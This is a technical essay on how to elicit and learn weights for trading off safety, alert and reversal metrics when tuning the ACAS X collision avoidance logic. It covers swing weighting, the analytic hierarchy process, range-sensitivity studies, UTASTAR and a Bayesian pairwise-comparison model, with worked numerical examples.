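Strengthening an alert means demanding a faster climb or descent while it is in force. The 6% increase in strengthening in the last row broke the team's own rule that ACAS X must equal or beat TCAS on every metric. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the least disruptive alert that is safe and strengthens it if necessary, while TCAS often starts with a disruptive alert and weakens it later. This is a reasonable defence, but it amounts to accepting more strengthening in return for fewer disruptive alerts. They don't say how large an increase would have been too much.

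Complaints were enough for most of this work because ACAS X could improve on TCAS in almost every metric at once, and such improvements don't require weights. Once no such improvements remain, an engineer can tell from a complaint like "too many reversals" that the reversal cost should go up, but not whether to double it or multiply it by ten, or how many extra NMACs would be acceptable in exchange for fewer reversals. A computer search also needs a single score for every policy it tries.

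### Swing weighting

If experts rate each metric's importance from 0 to 100, nobody can interpret the ratings without knowing how much each metric varies. *Swing weighting* therefore includes each metric's range in the question experts are asked.

Suppose the candidate policies have the following worst and best values per encounter (all invented):

| Metric | Worst | Best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
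| NMAC rate | 0.00010 | 0.00004 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Alert rate | 0.56 | 0.24 | 50 | 0.29 |
| Reversal rate | 0.010 | 0.004 | 25 | 0.14 |

The expert imagines a policy with the worst value on every metric and chooses the one metric they would most like to move to its best value. Here they choose the NMAC rate, so improving it gets 100 points. The expert then chooses the next metric to improve and compares that improvement with the first. Cutting the alert rate from 0.56 to 0.24 seems half as valuable, so it gets 50 points, and the reversal rate gets 25. Dividing each metric's points by the total of 175 gives its weight. To score a policy, the designer rates each metric from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and takes the weighted sum.

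The points imply a trade-off between NMACs and alerts. If 0.00006 fewer NMACs is worth 100 points and 0.32 fewer alerts is worth 50, one NMAC counts as much as about 10,700 alerts. Policies A and B from the previous section differ by 8,000 alerts per NMAC, so A is preferable if their reversal rates are the same. The ratio is worth showing to the expert, because an expert who is comfortable with the points may still reject it.

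### The analytic hierarchy process

The *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), devised by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, asks experts to compare metrics two at a time. For each pair, they say which metric is more important and by how much, from 1 for equally important to 9 for extremely more important. Suppose an expert rates NMACs as 3 against reversals and 5 against alerts, and reversals as 3 against alerts:

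| | NMACs | Reversals | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reversals | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Alerts | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

With three metrics, one can multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root and divide it by the sum of the three cube roots. The cube roots are 2.47, 1 and 0.41, so the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. For larger tables, Saaty's method uses the principal eigenvector, which gives the same answer when there are three metrics.

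The answers in this table don't quite fit together. If NMACs are three times as important as reversals, and reversals three times as important as alerts, then NMACs should be nine times as important as alerts, not five. The *consistency ratio* measures such disagreement:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{(\lambda_{\max} - n)/(n-1)}{\mathrm{RI}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of metrics, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which equals $n$ if the answers agree perfectly and exceeds it otherwise. RI is the average value of the numerator for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three metrics. In the example, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.04 and the ratio is 0.03, well below the usual limit of 0.10. If the expert had called NMACs and alerts equally important and kept the other answers the same, the ratio would have been 0.48, high enough that the analyst should ask again.

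A low consistency ratio shows only that an expert's answers agree with each other. An expert who misunderstood what counts as an alert could be consistent and still give useless weights.

The nine-point scale is also restrictive. Smith's weights of 0.95 and 0.05 have a ratio of 19, which no single answer can express. At the low end, changing an answer from 1 to 2 moves the larger of two weights from 0.50 to 0.67. The choice between policies A and B in the previous section changed at 0.545, which lies between these two values. Hayashi reviews modified scales, including a "balanced" one, but notes that a new scale does not necessarily solve the method's problems. He also describes a procedure that explicitly accounts for each metric's range.

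The best-known objection to AHP is *rank reversal*, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. In the original method, the options' ratings on each criterion must add up to 1, so every newcomer reduces the others' shares. Say safety and alerts have equal weight, and higher ratings are better:

| | Safety rating | Alert rating | Score with two policies | Score after adding a copy of A |
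|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 2 | 0.518 | 0.325 |
| Policy B | 1 | 5 | 0.482 | 0.349 |

Policy A beats policy B until someone adds an identical copy of A. The copy takes a large share of the safety points, where A was strong, but only a small share of the alert points.

Saaty replied that a copy can rightly change a preference, for example if an object is valued partly for its rarity. That may be true of a hat, but a collision avoidance policy doesn't get worse because another one resembles it. A more practical fix is to divide each rating by the best rating instead of the total. A then scores 0.70 and B 0.67, with or without the copy. This still fails if a new policy sets a new best rating. Adding a policy with a safety rating of 6 and an alert rating close to zero would reduce A to 0.45 and B to 0.58, putting B ahead.

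A policy search keeps adding new policies. With any method that defines its scale by the best and worst policies found so far, including swing weighting, a new policy can change the order of two old ones. Fixing the reference values before the search starts prevents this, and experts can still use AHP to weight the metrics.

### Do people adjust their weights to the range?

Swing weighting works only if experts adjust their points to the size of the swing. Suppose the designers drop the policies with the most and the fewest alerts, so that the remaining alert rates run from 0.48 to 0.32. This halves the swing, so it should get 25 points instead of 50. If the expert still gives it 50, one NMAC counts as only about 5,300 alerts, and B beats A although neither policy has changed. A stays ahead only if the expert gives the swing less than about 33 points.

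Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule. If the range of a metric with weight $w$ changes by a factor $T$, and its value rises evenly along the range, the new weight should be

$$w' = \frac{Tw}{Tw + (1-w)}$$

In the example $T$ is 0.5, so the weight on alerts should fall from 0.29 to 0.17.

They then tested whether people follow this rule. Psychology students weighted six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a liquefied natural gas plant. The researchers then changed the range of one attribute in each problem, for instance by making the worst environmental damage $12 million instead of $16 million, and had the students set their weights again. The students failed to adjust the weights correctly, even though the instructions told them to consider the ranges. In a second experiment, the researchers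 doubled the range of one of two attributes of a car and asked directly whether the weights should change, and most students said no.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have a plausible range of values in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to revise their weights when the list of options changes. If so, an analyst could ask people for that intuitive range and use it to elicit weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. They also confirmed that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. This error was smaller when they estimated the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly.

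Their *range sensitivity index* is 1 if people fully adjust their weights to the range and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects the published values. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results averaged 0.34. In a 1995 study by Fischer, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 and swing weighting scored 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one good a person would give up for a stated amount of another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found the same pattern and showed that AHP behaves like direct rating. AHP was significantly less sensitive than swing or trade-off questions, even when participants evaluated the options before weighting the criteria.

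These results favour swing weighting over AHP and plain importance ratings, but an index of 0.62 can still lead to the wrong choice. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest is the worst on everything else. If the price scale runs from $16,100 to $15,900 and the buyer doesn't adjust the weight, the cheapest car wins easily. With an index of 0.62, it still beats the best car by 5.07 to 4.94.

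Monat's remedy is to let people choose the ends of each scale from their own experience, such as $12,000 for an excellent price and $20,000 for a terrible one, and then ask for ordinary importance weights. He compared this with swing weighting on a similar choice of cars, with 42 graduate students and university staff. Everyone who used his method ranked the second-best car above the cheapest, while six people ranked the cheapest higher when they used swing weights. But the cheapest car cost $100 less and was only slightly worse on fuel economy and style, so those six may have preferred to save the money. Monat also designed the test to expose the weakness of scales that cover only the available options.

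The remedy doesn't remove the dependence on range. Participants' terrible prices varied from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same weight on price could still represent very different trade-offs. These scales, too, need weights that match their ends, although Monat argues that adding swing questions would count the range twice. The sensible procedure is to fix the ends in advance and then ask swing questions about them.

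Range affects purchases as well as stated weights. In a laboratory experiment, Somerville (2022), *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases, and the average participant was willing to pay about 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added. A given price difference apparently counts for less when prices are more spread out. Experts make the same mistake if they don't raise a metric's weight when its range widens, since each unit of the metric then counts for less. Asking experts to choose between policies may therefore not eliminate the problem.

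People also tend to give all attributes similar weights, which Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan call equalizing bias in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*. This would be a serious problem with a long list of metrics. The summary table for ACAS X has 22 rows, three of which concern safety. Equal weights would give safety 14% of the total, and splitting the alerts into more categories could reduce that further.

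The effect of these biases on real projects is less clear. The students in the first experiments had no stake in where a gas plant went, and a regulator who works with alert rates every day might show less bias. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) were surprised to find no reports of weighting biases in real applications. They doubted that the biases exist only in experiments and thought practitioners had ignored the risk.

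### A questionnaire for forty controllers

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used direct ratings and then checked the result against air traffic controllers' own choices. They wanted to grade language models on how well the models understand controllers' instructions. Ordinary accuracy scores treat all mistakes alike, although a wrong altitude is far more dangerous than a wrong radio frequency. The researchers therefore asked 40 controllers (30 from China, five from Singapore and five from India) to rate from 0 to 10 how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each type of information.

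They divided each average by the highest average and then assigned the results to a few round values:

| Information | Average rating | Divided by highest | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Aircraft call sign | 8.78 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Condition, such as "after passing a waypoint" | 5.10 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency | 3.90 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
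| Speed | 2.55 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

The rounding avoids false precision, but it also removes differences the controllers described. They considered a wrong speed clearly less serious than a wrong frequency, yet both got the same weight. The averages also hide disagreement. Half the ratings for conditions were below 4 or above 6.5.

Direct ratings are less of a problem here than they would be for alert rates. A model either recovers the altitude or misses it, so there is no range for the controllers to overlook. But this means an error of 1,000 feet counts the same as one of 10,000 feet.

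Chang and colleagues tried the weights in a weighted sum and in a weighted product. In the product, as in the desirability method that Frommann tested, trivial successes can't offset a serious mistake. When a model mistook a spoken "flight level 240" for 250, it scored 0.68 out of 1 with the sum but 0.02 with the product.

The controllers then saw pairs of model outputs and chose the safer one in each. The product matched their choices 76% of the time, the weighted sum 64%, and a standard accuracy score only 41%. The standard score was at a disadvantage because the researchers had built the pairs so that the output with more correct words had lost something critical. In a separate test, controllers rated 200 outputs for acceptability. The product again matched their judgements best, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.59 for the weighted sum.

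The exact weights made much less difference than the choice of formula. Raising or lowering the most important weights by 20% left the order of the eight language models unchanged, as did setting all the weights to 1. This stability is reassuring for a benchmark that ranks finished systems with widely different scores, but a policy search leaves less room for error in the weights because many of its candidates have nearly equal scores.

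## How do pairwise comparisons between policies become weights?

Chang and colleagues used controllers' choices to test weights that came from ratings, but weights can also be derived from choices. An expert looks at the simulated results of two policies and says which is better, or that they are equally good. After several such comparisons, an algorithm calculates which weights would explain the answers. In AHP, experts compare metrics instead of policies.

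### Why ask for a choice?

Compared with policy A, policy B produces 8,000 fewer alerts for each extra NMAC, so an expert who prefers B implies that one NMAC counts for less than 8,000 alerts. The expert doesn't need to know that number, the targets or what a safety weight of 0.5 means, because they compare the alert rates directly.

A single choice reveals little, though. The answer "B" is compatible with any safety weight from 0 to 0.545. Analysts can learn more from a *standard gamble*, which asks whether the expert would prefer one outcome for certain or, say, a 50% chance of a better one. Varying the chance reveals the ratio between two utilities. Lepird avoids such questions because they take more mental effort, which probably makes the answers noisier.

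The evidence that choices are easier is thin. In the description of *prefeR*, a software package for this kind of elicitation, Lepird (2022) says that research shows pairwise comparison to be more repeatable, transparent and intuitive than other techniques, but doesn't name the research. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) says that people often can't state a complete trade-off, but it cites Lepird's work for this. The claim is plausible, but these two sources don't support it independently.

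Some earlier methods used people's answers to estimate the value of each option on a fixed list. Urszula Chajewska and colleagues did this for prenatal counselling and, according to Lepird, considered it virtually impossible to learn the utility function itself. A policy search has to score policies that don't exist yet, so it needs the weights rather than values for a fixed list.

### UTASTAR

UTASTAR is a widely used method for deriving a utility function from choices. It improves on the UTA method (from the French *utilité additive*) of Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos. It uses linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a linear formula subject to linear constraints. *UTA Methods* (Siskos, Grigoroudis and Matsatsinis, 2016) describes the steps.

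The analyst first marks a few points on the scale of each metric, for example alert rates of 0.56, 0.40 and 0.24. The unknowns are the gains in utility from one point to the next, here $g_1$ from 0.56 to 0.40 and $g_2$ from 0.40 to 0.24. Policy A has an alert rate of 0.48, halfway along the first step, so its alerts contribute $0.5g_1$ to its utility. Policy B has a rate of 0.32, so its alerts contribute $g_1 + 0.5g_2$. No gain may be negative, so fewer alerts can never make a policy worse, and the gains across all metrics must add up to 1. If pilots begin to ignore alerts above a rate of 0.40, $g_1$ can be larger than $g_2$. The gains therefore determine the shape of each metric's utility as well as its weight.

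Every answer then becomes a constraint. If the expert prefers policy $x$ to policy $y$, the utility of $x$ must exceed that of $y$ by at least a small amount $\delta$. If the expert finds them equally good, the utilities must be equal. Experts sometimes contradict themselves, so the program can correct each policy's utility up or down, and it selects the gains that need the smallest total correction.

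Often many different sets of weights fit the same ranking without any correction. Despotis and Yannacopoulos (1990), in *Méthode d'estimation d'utilités additives concaves en programmation linéaire multiobjectifs*, applied a version of UTASTAR to an invented ranking of eight options with three objectives. One solution gave the second objective a weight of about 0.80 and the third a weight of 0.02, while another gave the third a weight of 0.35. Both reproduced the ranking perfectly. To deal with this, UTASTAR's last step finds the solutions that maximise each objective's weight in turn and averages them. Despotis and Yannacopoulos add that such instability is also a good reason to ask for more rankings.

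Lepird found that the method's learned curves stop at the best and worst values in the data, while a successful search will soon produce policies beyond them. He therefore forced the utility to be a plain weighted sum. He also found that the method has no natural place for what the designers already know, such as that fewer NMACs are better. A penalty for straying from an initial guess could add this knowledge, but choosing the size of the penalty is as hard as choosing the weights.

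His main objection is that many answers don't change the estimate. In a linear program, a constraint affects the solution only if the solution lies on the constraint's boundary. Suppose the answer "B" has limited the safety weight to between 0 and 0.545, and the program has returned 0.2. A second comparison then shows that the weight is below 0.40. The possible range has shrunk by more than a quarter, but 0.2 still satisfies both answers, so the estimate need not change. When Lepird plotted the error against the number of answers, only a small share of the answers reduced it.

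The objection is weaker against the full UTASTAR method, which includes an averaging step that Lepird's description omits. With that step, the estimate in this example would drop from about 0.27 to 0.20, because the largest possible weight has fallen.

*Ordinal regression revisited* describes a successor, UTA<sup>GMS</sup>, which considers every utility function compatible with the answers instead of choosing one. It produces one ranking of sure preferences and another of possible ones, which suits a choice among finished policies. However, a search based on expected improvement needs one score per policy.

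### A probability for every answer

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization*, Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer (2015) calculate how probable each answer would be under different weights, instead of requiring the weights to agree with the answers. Lepird's thesis sets out this approach in detail.

The model assumes that an expert has a typical weight for each metric but doesn't apply exactly the same weights every time. For each comparison, the expert draws a set of weights from a normal distribution, scores both policies with them and picks the better one. The weights vary independently, and the weight on metric $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The analyst wants to know the vector of mean weights, $\mu$.

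Let $d_i$ be the ratio to target of metric $i$ for policy A minus the ratio for policy B. Low scores are good, so the expert prefers B whenever the drawn weights $p$ make A's score higher, that is, when $\sum_i p_i d_i > 0$. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so the score difference has

$$\text{mean } \sum_i \mu_i d_i \quad\text{and standard deviation}\quad s = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 d_i^2}$$

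The probability that a normal variable exceeds zero depends only on how many standard deviations its mean lies above zero. This gives

$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i d_i}{s}$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve.

The equation in Lepird's thesis has the variance, $s^2$, in place of $s$, which must be a mistake. The mean and standard deviation are both in score units, so their ratio has no units, but dividing by the variance would make the probability depend on the size of the units. *R/likelihood.R* (2022), a source file from the package Lepird later wrote, shows that the package uses the standard deviation. In *Authors and Citation*, Lepird gives the journal paper as the work to cite for the package. The same division appears in a much older model of paired comparisons by the psychologist Louis Thurstone,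 in which people perceive the value of each object with some error. TU Delft's *Unibalance Help mathematical background* describes that model.

The difference is large for A and B, where $d$ is −0.33 for safety and 0.40 for alerts. If both mean weights are 0.5, the mean score difference is 0.033. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight, $s$ is 0.052, so $z$ is 0.64 and the model gives B a 74% chance of being preferred. Dividing by the variance would make $z$ about 12 and raise that chance to almost 100%. The correction to the formula doesn't show which divisor produced the thesis's results, because the package is written in R and the thesis describes an implementation in Julia.

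Experts may also say that two policies are equally good. The model interprets this as a score difference close to zero. Lepird set the limit after some experimentation, and with the corrected divisor it becomes half a standard deviation on either side:

$$P(\text{equally good}) = \Phi(z + 0.5) - \Phi(z - 0.5)$$

For A and B with equal mean weights, this is 32%. The model is flawed here because the chances of "B", "A" and "equally good" are 74%, 26% and 32%, which add up to more than 100%. A consistent version would subtract the middle band from the other two answers, leaving 56% for B and 13% for A.

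Users of the package should also check the scale of their metrics, because its band extends 0.5 score units on either side, not 0.5 standard deviations. For A and B, a score difference of 0.5 is very large, so the answer "equally good" would have a probability close to 100% whether the mean weights were 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. The answer would therefore provide almost no information about the weights.

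### What one answer does to the weights

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of mean weights after the answers is proportional to its probability beforehand, the *prior*, multiplied by the probability of each answer under those weights:

$$P(\mu \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(\mu) \prod_{\text{answers}} P(\text{answer} \mid \mu)$$

The result is the posterior. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only five mean safety weights are possible, each with a prior probability of 20%, and that the weight on alerts is always 1 minus the weight on safety:

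| Mean weight on safety | Chance of the answer "B" | Posterior after "B" | Chance of "equally good" | Posterior after "equally good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 36% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | 36% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 27% | 32% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.00003% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The answer "B" nearly rules out a weight of 0.9, because an expert with that weight would almost never give it. The average safety weight falls from 0.50 to 0.28. The answer "equally good" is more informative here than "B", because it implies that the expert considers one NMAC about as bad as 8,000 alerts.

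An answer that agrees with the current estimate still changes the posterior. If the expert prefers B again in a second comparison with the same differences, the posterior for a weight of 0.5 drops from 27% to 21%. The method can also use contradictory answers. If the expert prefers B the first time and A the second, the posterior for 0.5 rises to 93%, because only someone nearly indifferent between the two would be likely to give both answers.

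These updates depend on the standard deviation the analyst chose for the weights. With a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, an expert whose mean safety weight is 0.9 would prefer B about 5% of the time, so a single "B" would be far weaker evidence against that weight. Lepird used the same fixed value for all metrics and found that the results weren't very sensitive to it. With a smaller value, learning was somewhat faster when the answers were consistent and somewhat slower when they weren't.

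The model also treats every answer as an independent draw, which is reasonable when an expert wavers but not when they misunderstand something. An expert who misreads how the NMAC rate was calculated will make the same mistake in every comparison, and further answers will only make the wrong weights look more certain.

### Priors and the single best estimate

Designers usually know the sign of each weight and have a rough idea of its size. When they do, Lepird suggests an exponential prior, which allows only positive weights, has the designer's guess as its mean, and assumes as little as possible beyond that. The estimates stay close to the guesses when there are few answers and depend less on them as more answers come in.

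Real weights can take any value, so the computer can't list them all as the table did. Instead, it can look for the peak of the posterior, called the *maximum a posteriori* estimate. If the posterior had several peaks, a method that only moves uphill might stop at the wrong one, as a search for cost parameters might. Lepird proves that this can't happen when the standard deviations are fixed and the utility is linear.

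The proof depends on *log-concavity*. A function is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. The normal cumulative function is log-concave and its argument $z$ is linear in the mean weights, so the probability of each clear preference is log-concave in those weights. The probability of "equally good" is also log-concave, because it is the area under a normal curve over a band of fixed width. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, and a sum of functions that never curve upwards never curves upwards. If the prior is log-concave, so is the posterior, and any local peak is also the highest point.

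The theorem guarantees a single peak only if the prior is *strictly* log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere. A normal prior satisfies this. Lepird says that an exponential prior does too, but its logarithm is a straight line. Any peak the computer finds with an exponential prior is still the best available, although the theorem no longer rules out several equally good estimates.

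An exponential prior is also highest at zero, so with few answers the posterior's peak can lie at or near zero for some metrics. The posterior mean is often a better choice. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) estimates it by taking random steps through the possible weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited points estimates the mean, and their spread shows how uncertain the weights still are. Lepird got good results with this method for up to twelve weights.

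He also recalculates the posterior from all the answers whenever a new one arrives. Earlier Bayesian methods updated the previous posterior and had to approximate it with a normal distribution each time. Recalculating takes a few seconds longer, which hardly matters compared with the simulation time.

### The logistic alternative

Another common model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, uses a logistic curve. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which policy $x$ is better than policy $y$ in score, then

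$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha \Delta}}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a more reliable expert. To give B the same 74% chance over A when the weights are equal, $\alpha$ must be about 31.

The two models then give surprising answers very different probabilities. For an expert with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of preferring B is about 1 in 3.4 million under the normal model and about 1 in 3,400 under the logistic model. If this expert clicks the wrong button once, the weights will change much more under the normal model. The logistic model seems safer when experts are tired or the questions are confusing, although even 1 in 3,400 underestimates how often people make mistakes.

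The normal and logistic models also give different predictions for nearly identical policies. Suppose two policies differ in the same directions as A and B but only by a tenth as much. In the normal model, the mean score difference and the standard deviation both shrink to a tenth, so the chance that the expert prefers the second policy stays at 74%. In the logistic model, it falls to about 53%. The gap is wider when one policy has 1% fewer NMACs and the two are otherwise identical. With equal mean weights, the normal model gives a probability close to 1 that the expert will choose the safer policy, since any positive weight on safety favours it. The logistic model puts that probability at about 54%.

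The logistic model is more realistic if experts overlook small differences. The normal model suits experts who read the figures carefully but aren't sure how much each metric matters. Asking experts to compare a few pairs in which one policy is slightly better on every metric would help show which description fits them.

### What comparisons can't reveal

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number, so it never changes which of two policies scores higher. An expert with weights of 5 and 5 makes the same choices as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If an expert always applies the weights consistently, even an unlimited number of comparisons can show only the proportions between the weights, not their overall size.

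In the normal model, the overall size of the mean weights is meaningful because the standard deviation is fixed. Large mean weights describe an expert who rarely wavers. If the prior is flat and the expert gives only clear, consistent preferences, there is no finite best estimate, because doubling all the weights always makes the observed answers slightly more probable. An informative prior prevents this.

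To measure the error of an estimate, Lepird therefore uses the angle between the estimated weights $\hat p$ and the true weights $p$:

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\hat p \cdot p}{\lVert \hat p \rVert\, \lVert p \rVert}\right)$$

The angle between (5, 5) and (0.5, 0.5) is zero, as it should be. The angle between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is 39 degrees.

Lepird argues that this angle is closely related to how much worse the final policy will be. If the achievable outcomes form a sphere, an error of 10 degrees lowers utility to 1.5% below the best attainable, and an error of 30 degrees lowers it to 13% below. Real fronts are less regular, and on one like Frommann's, even a tiny error in the weights can reverse the choice.

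The angle also depends on the scale of the metrics. If someone doubles the alert target and adjusts the weights to keep the same trade-offs, the angle grows from 39 to 51 degrees, even though both experts would still make the same choices. The angle is useful for comparing methods on the same data, but it is a poor guide to whether an estimate is good enough for a particular system.

Pairwise comparisons can't show whether a policy is acceptable, because an expert who prefers B to A may think both are unsafe. A limit on near mid-air collisions (NMACs) has to come from a separate question.

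### Tests with simulated experts

Nobody knows a real expert's true weights, so Lepird first tested the method on simulated experts. He chose weights of 5, −1 and 2 for three metrics and created 100 designs with random values between 0 and 1 on each metric. The simulated expert then answered up to 50 questions about pairs of designs, and Lepird measured the angle between the estimated and true weights after each answer. He repeated each test 100 times, with a flat prior.

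The first simulated expert always preferred the design with the higher true utility. The second followed the logistic model, so it sometimes called two designs equally good or chose the worse one. Since the estimates came from the normal model, the second test also showed how well the method works when answers don't follow the model used for estimation.

| Method | Place with an infallible expert | Place with a fallible expert |
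|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, questions chosen to reduce uncertainty | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian, random questions | 2 | 2 |
| UTASTAR (linear), random questions | 3 | 4 |
| Bayesian, current best design against the likeliest to beat it | 4 | 3 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison of the two ways to calculate weights, because both used random questions. With an infallible expert, the Bayesian method was only moderately better. When Lepird resampled the results 10,000 times, UTASTAR did better in only 0.46% of the samples, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With a fallible expert, the Bayesian method was much better. UTASTAR eventually stopped improving and did only slightly better than guessing weights at random.

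Lepird attributes this to the linear program, which always picks a corner of the region of possible weights, while the true weights may be in the middle. Consistent answers shrink the region until the difference hardly matters, but contradictory answers prevent it from shrinking. UTASTAR might have done better with the averaging step that he left out, which is meant to avoid depending on a single corner.

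The settings for the fallible expert suggest that much of UTASTAR's failure may be due to the expert wrongly calling designs equally good, rather than to contradictory choices. The chance that this expert calls two designs equally good is $e^{-0.1\,\lvert\Delta\rvert}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their true utilities. For two random designs, $\lvert\Delta\rvert$ averages about 1.8, which makes the chance about 84%. Even for the best and worst possible designs, which differ by 8, it is 45%. Lepird says the settings produced a reasonable number of such answers, but if the printed values are right, this expert was indifferent most of the time. UTASTAR takes "equally good" to mean that the utilities match almost exactly, so it received many false equations.

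A real expert that indifferent would be of little use, so the size of UTASTAR's failure should count for little. The result with the infallible expert is more trustworthy, but it is based on only one set of true weights, three metrics and a utility function that Lepird knew to be linear.

### When the utility isn't linear

The derivation requires a score that is linear in the *weights*, but the score can be nonlinear in the metrics. For example, if the harm from alerts grows with the square of their rate, one can square the alert ratio before weighting it. This changes the differences $d$ but not the rest of the derivation. A weighted product also works if every metric is above zero, because its logarithm is a weighted sum that ranks the policies in the same order.

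The Chebyshev method gives no simple formula for the probability that an expert prefers B, because its score depends only on the largest weighted ratio. The computer has to estimate the probability by drawing many sets of weights around a candidate mean and counting how often the utility function ranks B above A. If B ranks higher in 700 of 1,000 draws, the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

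These estimates are noisy, so the usual hill-climbing methods may fail to find the peak, and the proof that there is only one peak no longer applies. Lepird suggests using a surrogate model to find the peak, or a form of MCMC that gives valid samples even from noisy probabilities, though more slowly. With three weights, 20 answers, 1,000 draws and 1,000 MCMC samples, the calculation took about 20 seconds on four processor cores. That would be too slow for choosing the next song on an internet radio station, but it is acceptable for designing a safety system.

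All this assumes that the designer has chosen the right kind of formula. UTASTAR depends less on that choice because it learns the curve for each metric from the answers, but it has more unknowns to estimate. Despotis and Yannacopoulos required each curve to be concave, so that every further improvement in a metric counts for no more than the last. This guarantees that a later search for the best solution to a linear problem won't stop at a local optimum when a better solution exists elsewhere. But in tests with ten invented rankings for each of ten problems, the restricted version reproduced the rankings less well than ordinary UTASTAR in 62% of cases and better in 18%.

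## Which comparisons should experts be asked to make, and how many?

A set of 100 simulated policies contains 4,950 pairs, far more than any expert could compare, and many of the answers would be predictable from earlier ones. A comparison with two possible answers supplies at most one bit of information, so singling out one policy among 100 can take seven answers even if each answer halves the list. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) notes that a comparison gives a robot less information than a demonstration, because it shows only which of two behaviours a person prefers and not what the person would do at every step.

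### Four ways to choose the next question

The *least expected entropy* rule aims for the most certainty about the weights. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible weights:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

For each pair of policies, the computer calculates the entropy of the posterior after each possible answer. It then averages these entropies, weighting each by the probability of that answer, and selects the pair with the lowest average. This rule did best in Lepird's tests with simulated experts.

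*Halving* rules choose questions by how much of the range of possible weights an answer would eliminate. One of them, Q-Eval, assumes that the expert never makes a mistake, so each answer rules out part of the range. It selects the question that comes closest to cutting the range in half. *Volume removal* extends the idea to experts who can make mistakes. It selects the question whose less informative answer would remove the largest share of probability.

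Volume removal can select questions whose answers reveal nothing about the weights. If the two policies are identical and the expert's answers follow the logistic model, each answer has a 50% chance under any weights. Either answer therefore removes half of the probability, which is the most the rule can guarantee. The entropy rule avoids such a question because asking it would not reduce the expected entropy.

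The *expected value of information* is the improvement in the policy that the designers would choose after hearing the answer. If $u(x)$ is the utility of policy $x$ and $r$ is the answer, then

$$\text{value} = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid r] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)]$$

A question has no value if the designers would choose the same policy whatever the answer.

The simplest rule is to have experts compare the current best policy with the one most likely to beat it. This did worse than asking random questions in Lepird's tests, but those tests measured the error in the weights, and the rule is meant to find a good policy.

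(Other rules are possible. Ren, Scott and Papalambros (2013), in *A scalable preference elicitation algorithm using group generalized binary search*, directly minimise the expected number of questions needed to find a person's favourite among a finite set of designs.)

### Two rules, two different questions

Suppose again that the mean safety weight is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and that the expert answers without error. Besides A and B, the search has found policy D, which hardly ever alerts. Per encounter, D has 0.00024 NMACs, which is 4 times the target, and 0.04 alerts, which is 0.1 times the target.

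| Question | Chance of each answer | Information | Expected score of the policy chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 bits | 0.983 |
| A or B? | A 40%, B 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.909 |
| A or D? | A 80%, D 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.882 |
| B or D? | B 80%, D 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.882 |

The entropy rule selects "A or B?" because that question splits the five weights most evenly. The value-of-information rule selects a question about D because it lowers the expected score by 0.101 instead of 0.075, and lower scores are better. If the expert's safety weight is 0.1, D scores 0.49 and B scores 0.84. That difference is large enough to make it worth checking whether the weight is that low, even though it probably isn't.

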